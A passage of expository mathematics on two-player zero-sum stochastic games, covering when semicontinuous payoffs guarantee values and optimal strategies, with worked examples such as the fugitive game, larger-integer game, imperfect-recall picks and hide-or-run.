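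The finite games also give the minimiser nearly optimal strategies. His optimal strategy in the m-stage game keeps the expected value of uₘ to at most vₘ, and since u never exceeds uₘ, the same bound holds for u. The searcher's ten-night plan limits the fugitive's chance to about 0.5002, whatever either of them does afterwards. His plans converge to searching with probability 1/2 every night, which is also optimal, though the theorem does not guarantee this. In other safety games the minimiser may have no optimal strategy, because his task is to reach a state.

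### Discounted payoffs

Suppose every stage reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. With weights that add up to 1, the payoff is

0.1 × [g₁ + 0.9g₂ + 0.9²g₃ + …].

With a discount factor of 0.9, the stages after stage N have total weight 0.9ᴺ, which is about 0.0097 for N = 44 and less than a millionth for N = 132. With a discount factor of 0.99, this weight first falls below 0.01 at N = 459. For any fixed factor below 1, the weight tends to 0 as N grows, so the payoff is continuous.

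Upper semicontinuity of the payoff therefore gives the maximiser an optimal strategy, and lower semicontinuity gives the minimiser one. Nowak states this as a corollary for every bounded continuous payoff when both players have finitely many actions and see everything after each move. In the finite model, the result also holds with private signals. The argument requires only that each finite-horizon game has a value and optimal strategies, which follows from von Neumann's and Kuhn's theorems, and that a subsequence of these strategies converges at each of the player's own histories.

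Cutting the game off also gives strategies with a known error bound. Let w be the value of the game that counts only the first 44 rewards, with the same weights. The maximiser's optimal strategy in that game guarantees him at least w in the endless game, and the minimiser's keeps the payoff to at most w + 0.0097. The value lies between these numbers, so both strategies are within 0.01 of optimal. But with private signals, the finite game may be far too big to solve as a matrix. A player with two signals and two actions has about 2 × 10²⁶ possible private histories in 44 stages, and a plan has to specify an action at each one.

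### Private signals and the largest reward

Gimbert and colleagues prove that a game with private signals always has a value when the payoff of a play is the supremum of its stage rewards, whatever information the signals give the players. This payoff is lower semicontinuous but generally not continuous. Once a reward of 0.7 has occurred, every continuation has a payoff of at least 0.7, so the payoff cannot jump up at the limit. Reachability is the special case in which the reward is 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere.

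Their proof stops the game after n stages and takes the largest reward so far, fₙ, as the payoff. With mixed strategies, the expected value of fₙ is linear in each player's strategy and increases with n to the expected payoff of the endless game. A minimax theorem for increasing sequences of such functions on compact convex sets then gives the value v.

The theorem concerns only the value, but the argument of the second proof shows that the minimiser also attains it. Let τₙ be his optimal strategy in the n-stage game and vₙ the value of that game. Since fₙ is at most the endless payoff f, vₙ is at most v. Take a subsequence that converges at every own history of the minimiser to a strategy τ*. For any strategy σ of the maximiser and any n ≥ m in the subsequence,

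E(fₘ; σ, τₙ) ≤ E(fₙ; σ, τₙ) ≤ vₙ ≤ v.

Letting n grow gives E(fₘ; σ, τ*) ≤ v, and letting m grow gives E(f; σ, τ*) ≤ v. So τ* is optimal.

This derivation uses twice the fact that only finitely many histories can occur by any given stage, even if the sets of states and signals are infinite. First, the n-stage game is equivalent to a finite matrix game, so τₙ exists. Second, only countably many of the minimiser's own histories can occur, so the subsequence exists. He can play anything at histories that cannot occur.

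The game of the fugitive illustrates this if we pay the searcher 1 for a catch, which makes the searcher the maximiser and the fugitive the minimiser. Suppose that neither player receives any signals. The fugitive's choice then matters only if he has stayed every night so far, and the searcher's only if he has always watched, because otherwise the outcome is already settled. Both can use the same strategies as before, so the value is still 1/2 and the fugitive's optimal strategy is still never to run.

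The maximiser has no such assurance, even in reachability games where both players see every state and action.

### From open sets to general state spaces

The theorem developed over four decades, mostly in its lower semicontinuous form. Blackwell calls the result for open winning conditions, such as reachability, "well-known, and not hard to see".

*An approximation theorem for infinite games* (Orkin, 1972) considers games with general payoffs in which the players move simultaneously, choosing from finite sets. It shows that if upper semicontinuous payoffs decrease at every play to a limit, the values of the games decrease to the value of the limit game. The payoffs uₘ in the second proof are such a sequence. Orkin also gave an increasing sequence of upper semicontinuous payoffs for which every game has value 0 but the limit game has value 1. In a simple example of this, only the minimiser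 acts, and he can stop once, at any stage, or never. The n-th payoff is 1 if he stops by stage n or never stops, and 0 if he stops later. He can make the payoff 0 by stopping at stage n + 1, so every game in the sequence has value 0. But at each play the payoffs increase to 1, so the limit game has value 1.

Sengupta (1975), in *Lower Semicontinuous Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, allowed the states to come from a compact metric space, such as an interval. He proved that a game with a lower semicontinuous payoff has a value and that one player has an optimal strategy. This implies that both players have optimal strategies in Shapley's game.

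Nowak extended the theorem to his countable games, in which the transition probabilities may depend on the whole history. He also answered a question that Orkin had left open by showing that when continuous payoffs converge at every play, but not monotonically, the values need not converge to the value of the limit game. In a simplified version of his counterexample, the maximiser chooses 0 or 1 at each stage, and the n-th payoff is 1 if his first 1 comes at stage n and 0 otherwise. He can get 1 in each of these games, but any given play has payoff 1 in at most one of them, so the limit payoff is 0 everywhere.

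Laraki, Maitra and Sudderth (2013), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Semicontinuous Payoff*, extended the theorem to Borel state spaces, which include the real line and most other spaces that arise in probability theory, but kept both players' action sets finite. An earlier working paper with the same title (Laraki, Maitra and Sudderth, 2005) had allowed compact metric sets of actions, provided that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. In both versions, the minimiser has a "subgame perfect" strategy, meaning one that is optimal after every history. Nowak (1990), in *Semicontinuous nonstationary stochastic games. II*, had already considered such strategies for lower semicontinuous payoffs.

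### Optimal after every history

An optimal strategy guarantees the value from the start of the game, but it need not take advantage of the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the minimiser chooses left or right. The payoff is 0 after left, and the maximiser chooses a payoff of 0 or 1 after right. The value of the game is 0, so a strategy that chooses 0 after right is optimal. But once the minimiser has chosen right, the value of the rest of the game is 1, and this strategy earns 0.

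Taking limits does not remove the defect, because if every strategy in a sequence makes this foolish choice, so does the limit. A strategy that is optimal after every history must guarantee v(h), the value of the rest of the game, after each history h, even if h could arise only through a mistake. This requirement makes sense when the players see the same history, but with private signals they generally have no common history from which to start a new game.

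One way to get such a strategy is to start with strategies that are nearly optimal after every history. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) proves that, for every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least his maxmin minus ε after every history. We take such strategies for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and pass to a limit along a subsequence. If the payoff is upper semicontinuous and there are countably many histories, the direct proof works from each history with this same subsequence, so the limit is optimal after every history.

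A second way needs no subsequence. Flesch and colleagues show that, after any history h, the one-stage game that pays the value of the resulting position has value v(h). If the maximiser plays an optimal mixed action of the corresponding one-stage game at every history, the expected value of the position never falls from one stage to the next, whatever the minimiser does. Starting from h, it is therefore at least v(h) after any number of stages.

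For a general payoff, a player could keep the value high for ever and never collect it. Upper semicontinuity excludes this. After the first t stages of a play p, some continuation pays at least the value of that position, minus an arbitrarily small amount. As t grows, these continuations agree with p for longer and longer, so p must pay at least the upper limit of the values along it. The expected payoff is therefore at least v(h). (The last step uses Fatou's lemma to exchange the limit and the expectation, which is legitimate because the payoff is bounded.)

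In the original game of the fugitive, the value is 1/2 every night that he is still hiding and the minimiser has not yet searched. Running earns him 1 against a search and 0 against a watch, while staying earns 1/2 against either. Staying is therefore his only optimal action in the one-stage game, and staying every night is optimal in the full game. For the minimiser, any probability of searching from 0 to 1/2 is optimal in the one-stage game. But if he never searches, a fugitive who stays put remains free forever. The payoff lacks the semicontinuity the minimiser would need, so optimal play at each stage is not enough for him.

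*Blackwell Games* (Vervoort, 1996) describes the minimiser's optimal strategy for lower semicontinuous payoffs in the same way. At every position, the minimiser plays an optimal strategy for the one-round game whose payoffs are the values of the positions that can follow. Vervoort obtains these values as limits of the values of finite games.

This construction also explains why some optimal strategies can be stationary. In a safety game with visible states, as long as the play has avoided the bad states, the value of a position depends only on the current state, so the maximiser can use the same optimal mixed action each time he returns to that state. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) notes that the player with the safety objective always has an optimal stationary strategy. The same reasoning applies to Shapley's discounted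 game. Past rewards only add a constant to the one-stage game, and discounting later rewards only rescales it, so neither changes which mixed actions are optimal.

Without upper semicontinuity, a player may have an optimal strategy from each position but no single strategy that is optimal from all of them. In an example by Flesch and colleagues, the players take turns choosing left or right. Let r be the smaller of the numbers of times the two players choose right. The payoff is r/(r + 1), except that it is 0 if both choose right infinitely often. If the minimiser has chosen right k times so far, the value is k/(k + 1). The maximiser can guarantee this value by choosing right until he has done so at least k times and then choosing left for ever. But if the minimiser always chooses right, the value of the position tends to 1, so a strategy that is optimal after every history would have to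 achieve a payoff of 1, which is impossible because every payoff in this game is less than 1.

Flesch and colleagues also consider permitted errors that vary with the history. When the error is fixed, a player may be able to stay within it even though no optimal strategy exists. In the game of waiting or stopping, for example, a player can always stay within ε of the value by stopping as soon as stopping gives a payoff of at least 1 − ε. But in every game with finitely many actions, countably many states and a bounded payoff, positive errors can be chosen for each history so that if the maximiser has a strategy that stays within them after every history, he also has one that has no error after any history. These errors shrink so quickly that replacing each mixed action by a nearby optimal action of the one-stage game has a negligible effect on the distant future.

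### Closed conditions inside other conditions

Games with semicontinuous payoffs can also approximate other games. A winning condition is closed if every loss is settled at some finite stage, as in a safety game. The payoff that is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss is then upper semicontinuous. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues show in *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* (2022) that, in games with simultaneous moves, every Borel winning condition contains closed conditions whose minmax values are arbitrarily close to its own. They credit Donald Martin with the case of two players and finitely many actions.

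Suppose the players repeat the game of matching coins, and the maximiser wins if he matches infinitely often. This condition is not closed, because no finite run of mismatches rules out a win. We can divide the stages into blocks, with k + 7 stages in the k-th block, and require at least one match in every block. A maximiser who meets this stricter condition matches infinitely often, and any failure is clear by the end of a block. If he tosses his coin at every stage, he fails in the k-th block with probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺⁷⁾. These probabilities add up to 2⁻⁷, so he meets the stricter condition with probability above 0.99.

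With two players and finitely many actions, the maximiser has an optimal strategy for each closed condition. If the closed condition's value is within ε of the original condition's, that strategy is ε-optimal in the original game. To satisfy the closed condition, the maximiser only has to avoid a list of finite histories, even when the original condition is much more complicated.

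## What the argument assumes: finite choices, countable histories, memory

Besides the semicontinuity of the payoff, the proofs used three facts about the player whose optimal strategy we want, each in a different step. He has finitely many actions at each stage, he has countably many histories of his own, and he remembers what he has seen and done.

### Infinitely many actions

If a player has infinitely many actions, the strategies σₙ may have no limit strategy even at a single own history, for example when σₙ chooses the integer n with probability 1. The first step of the construction then fails because it needs the player's mixed actions to form a compact set.

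That step does not use the opponent's mixed actions, so Nowak can allow the maximiser countably many actions and still find an optimal strategy for the minimiser. The maximiser may have only nearly optimal strategies.

If both players choose from infinite sets, the game may not even have a value. Suppose both name a positive integer at the same time. The maximiser receives 1 if his integer is larger, 1/2 if they tie and 0 if his is smaller. For any lottery the maximiser uses and any ε > 0, there is an integer N such that he names N or more with probability less than ε. If the minimiser names N, the expected payoff is less than ε, so the maxmin is 0. By symmetry, the minmax is 1.

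This game lasts for one stage, so its payoff is continuous, and no condition on the distant future could give it a value. Blackwell therefore calls his restriction to finite action sets essential. Limiting just one player's choices restores the value in this game. If the maximiser can name no number above 1,000, the minimiser wins by naming 1,001.

### Compact action sets

An infinite action set can sometimes replace a finite one if it is compact, meaning that every sequence of actions has a subsequence that converges to an action in the set. The interval [0, 1] is compact, and the positive integers become compact if we add an action ∞ as the limit of ever larger integers. The probability distributions over such a set also form a compact set, if convergence means that the average of every continuous function converges. The strategy of naming n then converges to the strategy of naming ∞ as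 n grows. In the one-player game that pays 1 − 1/n for naming n, the payoff is continuous only if ∞ pays 1, so naming ∞ is optimal.

A compact action set does not guarantee an optimal action if the payoff or the transition probabilities are discontinuous. Suppose a player picks x between 0 and 1, with both endpoints allowed. If x < 1, he moves with probability x to a state that pays 1 forever, and otherwise to a state that pays 0 forever. If x = 1, he moves to the state that pays 0 for certain. No action is optimal, because for any x below 1 he could do better by choosing a number closer to 1.

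*A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) states the standard result for finitely many visible states. If both players have compact action sets, and rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions, then every discounted game and every game with a fixed number of stages has a value. The usual proof solves the one-stage game at each state. That game has a continuous payoff on compact sets, so both players have optimal mixed actions in it. In the discounted game, these actions make up optimal stationary strategies, as they do with finite action sets. The proof does not take limits one history at a time, because a player with a continuum of actions also has a continuum of own histories.

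With finitely many states and actions, the discounted values converge as the players become more patient, but Vigeral constructs a game with four states and compact action sets in which they do not. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) gives a simpler example, in which play moves between a low state and a high one. In the low state the maximiser picks a number α, which moves play to the high state with probability α but traps it in a low state for ever with probability α². In the high state the minimiser picks β, which moves play to the low state with probability β but traps it in a high state for ever with probability β². The payoff is 0 in low states and 1 in high states. Let λ be the weight of the first stage in the discounted payoff, so that a small λ means patient players.

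A smaller α makes the maximiser less likely to be trapped but slows him down. For small λ, he loses a fraction of about α of the value to the risk of being trapped and about λ/α to the delay. The total is smallest at α = √λ, where it is 2√λ. The minimiser faces the same choice. If the maximiser loses a fraction a and the minimiser a fraction b, the value v is close to b/(a + b), the solution of a × v = b × (1 − v). When both can pick any number from 0 to 1/2, a and b are equal and the value tends to 1/2.

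Now let the maximiser pick only from 0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, which is still a compact set. If √λ = 1/256, he can pick √λ itself, and the value is close to 1/2. If √λ = 1/512, his best choices are 1/256 and 1/1024, each with a loss of 2.5√λ, so the value is close to 2/(2 + 2.5) = 4/9. As λ tends to 0, the value keeps moving between about 1/2 and about 4/9.

Optimal strategies can also exist when an action set is not compact, if the extreme actions are clearly bad. Suppose the maximiser picks x between 0 and 1, the minimiser picks any real number y, and the minimiser pays the distance between them. The minimiser has no reason to go far outside the interval. He limits his loss to 1/2 by picking y = 1/2, and the maximiser guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1/2 by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both strategies are optimal. *Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum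 Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2016) develops conditions of this kind for one-stage games. Its conditions for both players to have optimal strategies still imply that at least one player's action set is compact.

### Uncountably many own histories

The diagonal argument lists the player's own histories and, for each one in turn, takes a further subsequence of the strategies. If a signal can be any number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many histories, so they cannot be listed.

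Suppose a player receives a signal s, uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and then plays 0 or 1. Let σₙ be the strategy that plays the n-th binary digit of s. For any single signal, some subsequence of these strategies converges at that signal, but every fixed subsequence fails to converge at almost every signal. This is because the binary digits of s behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, and so do the digits that any fixed subsequence picks out. A sequence of 0s and 1s converges only if it is eventually constant, which has probability 0 for coin tosses.

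Tychonoff's theorem still applies, since any product of compact sets is compact. It gives limits of generalised subsequences, which may use uncountably many indices. But here such a limit f is useless as a strategy. Changing finitely many digits of a signal s does not change the prescribed action f(s), because the indices eventually pass any fixed digit. So if the set of signals at which f plays 1 had a probability, that probability would be 0 or 1, by Kolmogorov's zero–one law. But swapping every 0 and 1 in the digits of s also swaps the two actions, so the probability would have to be 1/2. The set therefore has no probability, and a player who used f would have no expected payoff.

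### Limits of averages

The remedy is to define the limit by average play over sets of signals instead of play at each signal. For signals between 0 and 1/2, σ₁ always plays 0, but every later σₙ plays 1 at exactly half of them. On any interval, the share of signals at which σₙ plays 1 tends to 1/2 as n grows. In this averaged sense, σₙ converges to the strategy that ignores the signal and plays 1 with probability 1/2.

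In the general definition of this convergence, a strategy and the distribution of the signal together give a joint distribution of the signal s and the action a. Strategies converge weakly if the expected value of g(s, a) converges for every bounded function g that is measurable in s and continuous in a. If the action set is compact, the joint distributions with the given distribution of signals form a compact set. For signals in the usual spaces, each of these joint distributions comes from a strategy, which draws the action from its conditional distribution given the signal.

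Weak limits preserve the payoff guarantees used in the earlier proofs. Suppose each strategy σₙ guarantees the player at least v − 1/n, and the sequence converges weakly to σ. Fix the opponent's strategy τ, and let g(s, a) be the player's expected payoff when he sees s and plays a. His expected payoff from σₙ is the average of g over s and a, so it converges to his expected payoff from σ, which is therefore at least v. This holds for every τ, so σ guarantees v.

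*Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Weber, 1985) uses joint distributions of signal and action as strategies and proves that Nash equilibria exist. *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (Balder, 1988) substantially improves this result and states it for behaviour strategies, which are rules that assign a lottery over actions to each signal. It uses a theory of weak convergence for such rules.

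The joint distribution of the two players' signals matters when both strategies vary at once. Suppose both players see the same signal s and play its n-th binary digit, so their actions always match. As n grows, each player's strategy converges weakly to a fair coin toss that ignores the signal, and two independent tosses match half the time. If the payoff is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is 1 for every n but 1/2 at the pair of limits.

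Milgrom and Weber exclude such cases by assuming that the joint distribution of signals is absolutely continuous, which means that any set of signal pairs that would have probability 0 if the signals were independent also has probability 0 in the game. Two identical uniform signals violate this condition because they always coincide, whereas two independent uniform numbers coincide with probability 0. The condition always holds when there are countably many signals.

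Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, prove two theorems for zero-sum games in which each player sees a signal and moves once. Both assume compact action sets and a bounded payoff that is continuous in the actions for every hidden state. The first theorem also assumes absolute continuity, which lets the proof replace the signals with independent ones and multiply the payoff by a density to compensate. The second theorem doesn't need absolute continuity, because a zero-sum proof varies one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed, and the expected payoff is then continuous however closely the signals are related. In the digit-matching game, for example, the players can treat each s as a separate coin-matching game, and the value is 1/2.

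With several moves, averaging each move separately can lose the correlation between them. Suppose a player sees s, acts twice and receives 1 if his two actions agree. Let σₙ play the n-th digit of s both times, which always earns 1. Averaging the moves separately gives two independent coin tosses, which earn 1/2 in expectation. But the joint distribution of s and both actions converges to that of a player who tosses one coin and plays the result twice. If he remembers his first action, he can do this with a behaviour strategy, tossing the coin at his first move and repeating that action at his second.

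### A player who forgets

Suppose the minimiser secretly chooses 0 or 1. The maximiser then picks 0 or 1 twice, but by the second pick he has forgotten the first. He receives 1 if both picks equal the minimiser's number and 0 otherwise.

In a behaviour strategy, the maximiser picks 1 with probability p the first time and q the second. He wins with probability pq if the hidden number is 1, and (1 − p)(1 − q) if it is 0. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Choosing p = q = 1/2 achieves this, so the maxmin is 1/4. If the minimiser chooses 1 with probability r, the maximiser can reply by always picking 1, which wins with probability r, or always picking 0, which wins with probability 1 − r. One of these is at least 1/2, and when r = 1/2 no reply wins with probability above 1/2, so the minmax is 1/2.

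The limit argument works here. The maximiser has two decision points, so his behaviour strategies form the compact square of all pairs (p, q). Since the payoff is continuous on this square, some strategy attains his best guarantee. The game still has no value in behaviour strategies, because the most a forgetful maximiser can guarantee is less than the least his opponent must concede.

The maximiser can close the gap by tossing a single coin before the game to decide whether to pick 1 twice or 0 twice. He then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the hidden number is, so the value with mixed strategies is 1/2. Kuhn's theorem does not supply an equivalent behaviour strategy, because he lacks perfect recall. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both belong to the square, but their midpoint (1/2, 1/2) represents a player who tosses a new coin for each pick, so his picks differ half the time.

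Whether the advance coin toss is legitimate depends on what the model represents. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study a footballer who chooses a side before the whistle and again before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. In their version the maxmin is 0 and the minmax is 1. They exclude mixed strategies because following a plan picked at random beforehand would itself be a form of memory. They also prove that, for any class of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, an ε-equilibrium exists if the gap between maxmin and minmax is at most ε. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Conversely, if an ε-equilibrium exists, the gap is at most 2ε.

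A forgetful player's coin toss makes more sense if the player represents a team. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one teammate learns a random bit and publicly announces a bit. The second teammate and an opponent then both guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. Without a shared coin, any information in the announcement also helps the opponent, and the team can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed, the second teammate always guesses correctly while the opponent learns nothing, and the team wins half the time.

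A game in which players forget can still have a value. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives an exact test for two-player games where all forgetting can be traced to a player's own past actions. Such a game has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies exactly when the same game with the lost memories restored has an equilibrium in which the players do not use them. In the game of two picks, a maximiser with his memory restored can guarantee 1/2 only by tossing a coin for the first pick and then repeating it. This requires him to use the restored memory, so the original game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

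### Where convexity enters

Compactness and upper semicontinuity ensure that a player attains his best guarantee. To prove that this guarantee equals the minmax, we also need to be able to average strategies. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, attributes a suitable theorem to Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan. In the notation used here, it says that the maxmin equals the minmax if:

- the maximiser's set of strategies is compact;
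- for each fixed τ, the expected payoff E(σ, τ) is upper semicontinuous in σ;
- for any two strategies of the maximiser and any weights, he has a strategy that does at least as well as their weighted average against every τ;
- for any two strategies of the minimiser and any weights, he has a strategy that pays no more than their weighted average against every σ.

The theorem requires no topology on the minimiser's set. To prove it, let c be any number above the maxmin. Every σ has a guarantee below c, so for each σ there is some τ with E(σ, τ) < c. For a fixed τ, the set of all σ with E(σ, τ) < c is open, because E is upper semicontinuous in σ. These open sets cover the maximiser's strategies, so by compactness the sets for some finite list τ₁, …, τₖ also cover them. Every strategy of the maximiser therefore earns less than c against at least one of τ₁, …, τₖ.

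Now plot each σ as the point (E(σ, τ₁), …, E(σ, τₖ)), and include every point that is no larger in any coordinate. Because the maximiser can average his strategies, this set is convex. It contains no point whose coordinates are all at least c. A hyperplane therefore separates it from all such points, which gives non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ, adding up to 1, with

w₁E(σ, τ₁) + … + wₖE(σ, τₖ) ≤ c for every σ.

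The minimiser can average too, so he has a single strategy that keeps the payoff at or below this weighted average against every σ. The minmax is therefore at most c. Since c could be any number above the maxmin, the minmax equals the maxmin.

In the larger-integer game, the proof fails at the step from infinitely many opposing choices to finitely many. Every lottery of the maximiser does badly against some integer, but the maximiser can beat any finite list of integers by naming a larger one. In the game of two picks, the minimiser's two choices suffice for any c between 1/4 and 1/2, but the hyperplane the proof needs does not exist. The set of points given by the maximiser's strategies is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but no point with both coordinates at least 1/2.

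Sion's theorem weakens the averaging conditions. For each fixed τ and each number c, the strategies that earn at least c must form a convex set, with the mirror-image condition for the minimiser. But the theorem requires semicontinuity in both players' strategies, though only one of the two convex strategy sets has to be compact. Sion shows that semicontinuity is essential with a game in which both players choose a number from 0 to 1. The maximiser receives 0 if he chooses a number below 1/2 and the minimiser chooses 0, or if he chooses 1/2 or more and the minimiser chooses 1. Otherwise he receives 1. If the minimiser knows the maximiser's number, he can hold the payoff to 0. If the maximiser knows the minimiser's, he can always get 1. The convexity conditions hold, but semicontinuity fails because, when the minimiser chooses 1, the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as the maximiser's number reaches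 1/2.

The theorem of Kneser and Fan gives another proof that games with bounded upper semicontinuous payoffs have a value. If the maximiser has finitely many actions and countably many own histories, his behaviour strategies form a compact set, and the expected payoff is upper semicontinuous on it. With perfect recall, either player can convert a weighted random choice between two strategies into a single behaviour strategy. This proof doesn't require solving finite-horizon games first. Nowak instead applies Fan's theorem to a single stage, where the minimiser's finite action set provides the compactness and the maximiser can have countably many actions. The value of the last stage then becomes the payoff of a game one stage shorter, and repeating this step solves every finite-horizon game.

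Without perfect recall, the averaging condition may fail in almost any way. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) shows that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game with imperfect recall, as a function of the player's behaviour strategy. Some of these polynomials are concave, so the average of two strategies has a payoff at least as high as the average of their payoffs. Equilibria then exist without advance randomisation. But *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking concavity is NP-hard for games with polynomial payoffs, and therefore develops a sequence of increasingly strong tests, each running in polynomial time. For almost all concave games, some test in the sequence confirms concavity.

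### Forgetting the date

A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. The set of stationary strategies is compact when each state offers finitely many actions and there are at most countably many states. If the payoff is also semicontinuous in the right direction, a best stationary strategy therefore exists, but it may be far from optimal among all strategies.

This happens in Nowak's example with two alternating states, where the minimiser has to act differently at stage 3 alone, which no stationary strategy can do. The example answers a question of Sengupta's by showing that fixed transition rules and a semicontinuous payoff do not guarantee that an optimal stationary strategy exists.

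Unlike the player with two picks, this player gains nothing from a coin toss before the game, because each stationary strategy earns exactly 0 and so does any lottery over them. He needs to know the stage number. If we make it part of the state, the optimal strategy becomes stationary, but the game then has infinitely many states.

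## When the limit strategy is worthless: reachability and long-run averages

In each of the games below, a player can guarantee almost the whole value, but only if he eventually takes a decisive and risky step, such as running, declaring or stopping. Better strategies reduce the risk by delaying the step further, so under their history-by-history limit he never takes it. None of the payoffs is upper semicontinuous for this player, because a play in which he never takes the step can give him 0 even though plays that agree with it for arbitrarily many stages give him 1.

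### Hide-or-run

The game with the runner and the single snowball is called hide-or-run. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* traces it to Kumar and Shiau (1981). In each round the runner hides or runs, and the thrower waits or throws. The runner, who is the maximiser, receives 1 if he gets home dry and 0 otherwise.

| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
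| Runner hides | another round | 1 |
| Runner runs | 1 | 0 |

If the thrower throws while the runner is hiding, the snowball is gone and the runner can walk home. If the runner hides forever and the thrower never throws, the runner never gets home and receives 0.

Suppose the runner runs with probability ε in every round. If the thrower never throws, the runner is certain to get home dry eventually. If the thrower plans to throw in round n, the runner fails only if he hides for n − 1 rounds and then runs in round n. This has probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at most ε. A thrower who randomises only averages over such plans, so the runner's strategy guarantees at least 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the value of the game is 1.

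Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, obtain the same bound by a different route. Once the runner's stationary strategy is fixed, the thrower has a best reply that is also stationary. If he throws with probability x in each round, the runner gets home dry with probability

1 − xε/(ε + x(1 − ε)),

which is lowest when x = 1, where it equals 1 − ε.

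As ε tends to 0, the probability of running in any given round tends to 0, so under the limit strategy the runner never runs. If the thrower always waits, every strategy in the sequence gets the runner home with probability 1, after 1/ε rounds on average, but the limit strategy never gets him home, so its guarantee is 0.

Optimal strategies of finite games lead to the same limit. If the runner has only n rounds to get home, let vₙ be the value of the game, with v₀ = 0. His optimal strategy gives him the same chance of winning whatever the thrower does, so vₙ = 1/(2 − vₙ₋₁). The first values are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and in general vₙ = n/(n + 1). He runs in the first round with probability 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. In the limit he never runs, so he stays behind his rock for ever and loses. The fugitive in the earlier example also never ran in the limit, but he won by staying free for ever.

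No other strategy guarantees 1 either. If the runner would never run while the thrower waits, the thrower can wait forever, which gives the runner a payoff of 0. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability p. The thrower can wait until that round and then throw, which hits the runner with probability p.

Playing optimally in the one-stage game at each position fails here, although it is enough when the payoff is upper semicontinuous. The next position is worth 1 if the game goes on, so hiding earns 1 whatever the thrower does, while running risks 0. Hiding is therefore the only optimal action in the one-stage game, but a runner who always hides stays at a position of value 1 forever and never receives any payoff.

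*Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) determines the states of a finite reachability game from which the maximiser has an optimal strategy. His mixed actions must be optimal in the one-stage games, but they must also make progress towards the target and carry no risk of moving to a state from which he has no optimal strategy. Whenever he has an optimal strategy, he has a stationary one. Kiefer and colleagues give a simpler proof, which also allows the maximiser to have countably many actions.

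### The thrower's side

Since no payoff exceeds 1, every strategy of the thrower is optimal, but some are better than others. Asadi and colleagues give the example of the strategy described earlier, throwing with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, and so on.

It keeps the runner's chance strictly below 1, because the throw may never come if he waits for it, and he may get hit if he runs before it. But his chance of being hit falls the later he runs, from 1/4 in the first round to about 0.094 in the second and about 0.00014 in the eleventh.

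The thrower can also toss a secret coin to decide between never throwing and throwing with probability 1/2 in every round. A runner who runs in the n-th round is then hit with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. A runner who waits for the throw stays behind his rock forever with probability 1/2.

Both strategies are hyperoptimal, so they do strictly better than the value against every opponent. Asadi and colleagues make the snowball explosive to get a game in which one player has no optimal strategy and the other has no hyperoptimal one. If the thrower throws while the runner hides, the runner gets 1/2 instead of 1, and the other payoffs stay the same.

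The value of this game is 1/2. The runner guarantees (1 − ε)/2 by running with probability ε in each round, and the thrower limits him to at most 1/2 by throwing with probability 1/2 in each round. The runner has no optimal strategy. If he never runs, the thrower never throws and the payoff is 0. If he first runs with positive probability p in some round, the thrower waits until that round to throw, so the runner gets only (1 − p)/2.

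But for every strategy of the thrower, the runner has a reply that gives him an expected payoff of at least 1/2. Let qₙ be the probability that the thrower throws in round n if neither has acted yet. If every qₙ is above 1/2, a runner who always hides is certain to face a throw eventually and receives 1/2. If some qₙ is at most 1/2, the runner can hide until round n and then run. If the throw comes before round n, he receives 1/2. Otherwise his expected payoff is 1 − qₙ, which is at least 1/2.

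Both versions are absorbing games, in which the players stay in one state until the game ends with a payment, and endless play pays 0. In general, payments may be negative. Asadi and colleagues characterise exactly when the minimiser has a hyperoptimal strategy in these games. He never has one if the value v is zero or negative. If v is positive, he has one exactly when he has a stalling strategy, which is an optimal stationary strategy under which the game never ends as long as the maximiser uses only critical actions. Against any optimal stationary strategy of the minimiser, each action of the maximiser that can end the game earns at most v on average when it does so. An action is critical if, against every such strategy, it either earns exactly v on average when it ends the game or never ends it.

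In the original game, hiding is the only critical action. The payment is always 1 if the game ends while the runner hides, but the average payment is less than 1 if the runner runs and the thrower throws with positive probability. Never throwing is a stalling strategy, since a runner who only hides then stays behind the rock forever. With the explosive snowball, hiding is again the only critical action, but a thrower using an optimal stationary strategy must throw with probability at least 1/2. The game is therefore sure to end even if the runner only hides, so no stalling strategy exists.

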